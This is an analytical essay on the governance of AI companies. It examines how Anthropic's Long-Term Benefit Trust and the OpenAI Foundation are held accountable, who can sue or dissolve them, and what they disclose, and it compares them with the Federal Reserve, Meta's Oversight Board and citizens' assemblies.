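People may also get around a lock that has no legal override. OpenAI's investors and staff had no formal way to overrule the board in 2023, so they used job offers and threats to resign. A formal override at least requires a vote under rules written in advance. If trustees and shareholders disagree completely, a vote may do less damage than a week of mass resignation threats.

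The argument for removing shareholders' power to abolish the Trust is that they are most likely to use it when the trustees do what the lock was designed for and prevent the company from making a great deal of money. Shareholders have little reason to abolish a Trust that costs them nothing. And if the threat of a vote makes trustees give way in private, outsiders may think the Trust is stronger than it is.

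Both arguments are compatible with giving shareholders limited power over the Trust. Shareholders could have the power to replace captured trustees without being able to abolish the Trust or take its share. The rules could also require them to approve any change twice, a year apart. A mistake in the Trust's design would still need fixing after a year, by which time a dispute over a particular model would probably have ended. The delay would be harmful if the trustees were destroying the company, so an emergency procedure might be necessary, with the decision left to a court or someone else who did not own shares.

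Charity law already provides for outside approval. When a charity's original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can approve a new one close to the old, with the attorney general representing the public. Anthropic's Trust is not a charity, but the company's certificate of incorporation and the Trust Agreement could require comparable approval. This would slow the correction of real mistakes, and investors might dislike giving an outsider the final decision. But it would prevent the people with the most to gain from a change from approving it alone.

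## To whom unelected trustees answer

Trustees need some protection from dismissal to be independent of a company, but if nobody can dismiss them, they don't have to answer to anyone. Anthropic's Trust is closer to having too little independence than too little accountability. NPR reports that the company's seven founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders support them. Any one founder could block this by siding with the trustees. But two of the founders run the company that the trustees are meant to hold to its mission, and if the founders' 50.1% counts towards the majority, they may not need anyone else's votes.

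OpenAI is closer to the second problem, since no shareholder can remove the Foundation's directors. Jesse Fried told Fortune that they are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he worries because the arrangement has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable.

Trustees who are hard to dismiss can still be held to account in other ways. Judges, for example, can rule against powerful people without losing their jobs, but they have to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn their rulings. So it matters who can demand reasons from trustees and who can sue them, as well as who can remove them.

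| | Who can demand reasons | Who can sue | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The attorneys general | Presumably their fellow directors, or a court |
| Anthropic's trustees | Nobody outside the company and its shareholders, as far as is known | The company and large, long-standing shareholders | Their fellow trustees, when a one-year term ends. The founders and other shareholders can dissolve the Trust. |
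| Anthropic's directors | Shareholders, by inspecting company records | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | The Trust or shareholders, depending on the seat |

Accountability is separate from legitimacy, which concerns why these particular people may decide for everyone. A trustee could explain every vote to Anthropic's shareholders and still have no good claim to decide how much risk the rest of the world should bear.

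### The attorney general

Voters in California and Delaware elect the attorneys general who enforce the OpenAI Foundation's charitable duties, so ordinary people have some say in who holds the Foundation to its purpose, while Anthropic's arrangements give them no such say. But the two states have about 40 million residents, or roughly one in 200 of the people OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit, and few voters there choose an attorney general based on the candidates' views on AI.

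People without a vote can still try to persuade an attorney general to act. In 2025, groups with no clear right to sue OpenAI themselves petitioned the attorneys general, and OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control soon afterwards. But an attorney general can decline to act, and outsiders have little power to change that decision.

### The enforcers of Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's Trust Agreement names the company and large, long-standing shareholders as its enforcers, though Morley and colleagues do not say how much stock the shareholders need or how long they must have held it. The trusts chapter of the Delaware Code allows enforcers to have no fiduciary duty. If Anthropic's enforcers have no such duty, an investor could consider only the value of its own shares when deciding whether to sue.

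These enforcers discourage trustees from abusing their power but do little about neglect. They have good reason to act if trustees take bribes or use their votes to wreck the company, but much less if trustees leave board seats empty or never question management, since this costs the company and its investors nothing.

Anthropic could probably have chosen other enforcers for its Trust. The 2012 text of a Delaware trust law on Justia lets the creator of a purpose trust name people to enforce it, "whether or not born at the time of such designation". Under a law like that, Anthropic could name a university or a panel of citizens, and provide for enforcers from later generations. The courts offer the public less help because Anthropic's Trust already has enforcers. According to LegalFix's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019), Delaware's Court of Chancery appoints an enforcer when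 a trust names nobody or the last one can no longer serve.

Anthropic's trustees would answer to the attorney general if their trust were charitable. But it probably isn't, because they must also consider shareholders' financial interests.

### Shareholders with $2 million

Anthropic's directors, including those the trustees elect, answer to shareholders. Section 367 of the Delaware Code lets shareholders sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit, the public benefit and other people's interests. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. That would be $30 billion at Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, as reported by The Standard. Even at the listing price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, 2% was about $22 billion, more than any one founder owns.

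In a listed company, shareholders can sue if together they hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together. The listing therefore cut the threshold by a factor of more than ten thousand.

An AI safety charity could in theory buy $2 million of stock to sue over a reckless release. If it sued on the company's behalf, as shareholders usually do in such cases, it would normally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision. It would also have to first ask the board to act, or show that asking would be pointless. Shareholders who think the board cares too much about safety have the same right, so a hedge fund could challenge a six-month pause.

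The plaintiffs would be unlikely to win money from Anthropic's directors if the company's certificate contains the usual liability protection. Delaware lets that protection cover damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026) adds that, unless a public benefit corporation's certificate provides otherwise, directors with no conflict of interest do not count as disloyal or acting in bad faith just because they failed to balance the required interests properly.

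The same part of the law makes it hard to show that a director has a conflict of interest. When directors balance profit against the mission, owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict unless it would also create one at an ordinary company. Dario Amodei's $20 billion stake would therefore probably not by itself disqualify him from voting on whether to release a model.

A court order is a more realistic aim. If the directors had approved a release without looking at the safety tests, a judge might block it or declare the decision invalid. The board could then read the tests and properly approve the same release.

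Plaintiffs would also need evidence before they sued. The shareholders who lost the MPower case in July 2026 had not first used their right to inspect company records, and the court repeatedly pointed this out, according to Akerman, a law firm. Akerman advises companies to use the same failure against plaintiffs in future cases. For safety-minded shareholders, the right to inspect may be more useful than the lawsuit. It has no $2 million threshold, and it can produce board minutes that show what directors considered. But shareholders need a proper purpose for asking, Delaware narrowed the right in 2025 mostly to formal records, and the company can usually require them to keep what they find confidential.

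Humanity is the beneficiary in Anthropic's stated purpose, but under public benefit law the directors owe humanity no duty, and humanity cannot bring any of these cases. Someone injured by a model could still sue under ordinary injury law, but only after the harm occurred.

### Expertise and disinterest

Anthropic defends the trustees' legitimacy on the grounds that they know a lot and have nothing to gain. When Ben Bernanke joined them in July, Anthropic (2026) emphasised their range of expertise and their independence from management and investors. This argument has some force because the alternatives all have obvious defects. Managers and investors gain from speed, governments may want military advantage, and most voters have no time to study safety tests.

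Central banks are the best precedent for unelected trustees, since many countries let unelected experts set interest rates for everyone. But the Federal Reserve also has a public mandate. The president nominates its governors, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can change their powers. The Fed publishes how each member voted on interest rates and releases minutes three weeks after each meeting. Anthropic's trustees have similar independence but no public mandate, and they publish no votes or minutes.

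The philosopher David Estlund (2008) argues in *Democratic Authority* that knowledge doesn't give anybody the right to rule. He imagines people replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The trustees' defenders can answer that Anthropic would otherwise decide alone, so the trustees restrain a power that nobody elected either. This answer works well when trustees delay a model, but less well when they approve one, because they are then helping to decide which risks other people must accept.

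### Shareholders

Milton Friedman made the classic case that managers should answer to shareholders in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that a manager who spends the owners' money on a social aim is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the tax, without being elected to do either. The argument seems even stronger against trustees, who lose nothing if they are wrong. Hart and Zingales offer a milder version, in which shareholders vote on a company's social policy.

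In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Hiltzik complains that public shareholders will have "zero voice in how the company is run" and must trust the founders to do the right thing. He slightly overstates this, because Class A votes can matter when the founders are divided. But he is right that Anthropic asks shareholders to pay for a mission without giving them real control over it.

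Shareholders' consent can justify risking their own money, but not the lives of people who own no shares, which is the kind of risk the trustees are there to consider. Wealthier people also tend to have more votes because they own more shares. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the stock that households hold.

### A public part in choosing trustees

In 2016, Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never created the board, which would have gone much further than either company has in giving the public a say.

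A worldwide election would be very hard to run, but a company could adapt the assemblies of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, that the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for in *Open Democracy* (2020). It could draw 150 people by lot from several countries and ask them to question a shortlist of candidates and choose two of its five trustees. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider abortion before its 2018 referendum. Meta did something similar across borders in 2022, when it worked with Stanford University to bring together about 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual worlds.

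Another option is to share the appointments among several bodies, so that no single group can fill the board with its allies. Governments in the United Kingdom, for example, choose the BBC's chair and four other members of its board, and the BBC chooses the rest.

The main argument for these proposals is that insiders may not see their own oversights. In the Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, Sarah Kreps worries that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. The same could be true of trustees who choose one another.

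In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to let about 1,000 Americans help write the principles for an experimental model. Asking a similar group to choose a trustee would be a bigger step, because the group's decision would bind the company.

A company that organises a citizens' panel also chooses the experts who brief it and the candidates it sees, so somebody independent would have to run the process. Most of the people affected would not have voted for the panel's members either, though they would have had a chance of being on it. If a government appointed trustees, it could choose one to help it win a dispute with Anthropic over military use.

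### Only governments

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman as OpenAI board members, argue in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (The Economist, 2024) that a company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure for profit, so governments have to intervene. Others would object even to self-governance that could withstand this pressure. They think decisions about what dangers a whole society must accept belong to people that society can vote out, however wise a private trustee may be.

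This is the most principled of the four positions, but AI affects the whole world, and voters in India or Nigeria have no more say over the American government than over Anthropic's trustees. International agreements could help, but they take years.

Until the law specifies when developers must stop, somebody at Anthropic and OpenAI will make that decision, and trustees are probably a better choice than managers acting alone. The case for trustees is therefore strongest as a temporary check. It would be weaker if the companies used the trustees as a reason to avoid regulation. Hiltzik has a related worry about the rules that the big AI companies have proposed, which he regards as close to self-regulation (Los Angeles Times).

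### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, set up an outside board to review its decisions about what users may post. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, so that it could not punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding money. Members of the public could recommend candidates, but Facebook picked the four co-chairs itself and then chose the other early members with them. It announced the first 20 members in May 2020.

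Meta's Oversight Board publishes the reasons for its decisions. In January 2021 it overturned Facebook's decision in four of its first five rulings. That May it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but objected that the suspension had no time limit, and Facebook changed it to two years. Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular posts. It can reject broader recommendations but must respond to them publicly.

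The board could do less about things Meta didn't tell it. Later in 2021, after The Wall Street Journal exposed a programme that gave prominent users special treatment, the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about it. Meta also kept control of its general rules. When it loosened its policy on hateful content in January 2025, the board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily.

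Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can create a body that often overrules it in public, even if the company chose many of the members. Publishing the board's reasons probably helped, because anyone could see when Meta ignored a good argument. But restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while stopping a model could cost an AI company billions. Anthropic's trustees have more formal power than the Oversight Board because they elect company directors, but they explain much less of what they do.

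### What the guardians publish

As a charity, the OpenAI Foundation has to file a public tax return that lists its directors, their pay and its grants. The return does not show how the Safety and Security Committee decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI has not published the committee's decisions or the reasons for them, so outsiders know about the two delays the committee requested only because Zico Kolter testified about them.

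Anthropic's Trust has fewer obligations and does not have to publish its own agreement. When Anthropic announces new trustees, it does not disclose whether the existing trustees voted unanimously or whom else they considered.

Anthropic has started to publish more about its mission. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". Anthropic plans to produce a report every year, while Delaware law requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. The report assesses progress towards five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, but none of them covers how the trustees choose or supervise directors. The company wrote the report itself, and the trustees who oversee it contributed a closing commentary of about two pages.

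Trustees could publish their own record without revealing anything dangerous. It could include their votes and reasons for each appointment, the notices they received from the company, and whether they objected. They could withhold sensitive details for a few months, as the Fed delays its minutes. The best argument against this is that trustees and managers may speak less freely if they expect publication, and that either side may find it harder to back down once a disagreement is public. Delaying publication reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

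### Disclosure after the listing

Stavros Gadinis expects Anthropic's stock-market listing to produce much more information, partly because securities law requires it and partly because companies want investors to trust them. He told the Associated Press that a lot of people will now be asking Anthropic questions, according to the report on Boston 25 News.

The early evidence supports him. The Trust's terms were still undisclosed when Bilanz carried the Wall Street Journal's report on 22 October. By the listing four weeks later, reporters could explain who had the power to dissolve the Trust. Anthropic also filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). They disclose that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

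Listed companies also have to disclose more about their directors. They must report a director's departure within four business days, and if the director resigned over a disagreement with the company, they must describe the disagreement. Outsiders had to guess why Jay Kreps left in May, but they would learn more if a director resigned in protest now.

But the rule covers directors, not trustees, so Anthropic would have to explain a trustee's resignation only if the reason was likely to matter to investors or if silence made its other statements misleading. The same test applies to most of what trustees do. If they privately asked for two more weeks of safety tests and management refused, the effect on profits might be too small to require disclosure, even if the tests concerned a serious danger to the public.

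Securities law is designed to inform investors about financial risks, so it cannot fill this part of the gap. Anthropic and the trustees could fill it voluntarily by publishing the Trust Agreement and the related voting agreement in full, as loops has asked, and by promising to explain a trustee's departure, as the law already requires when a director resigns in protest.
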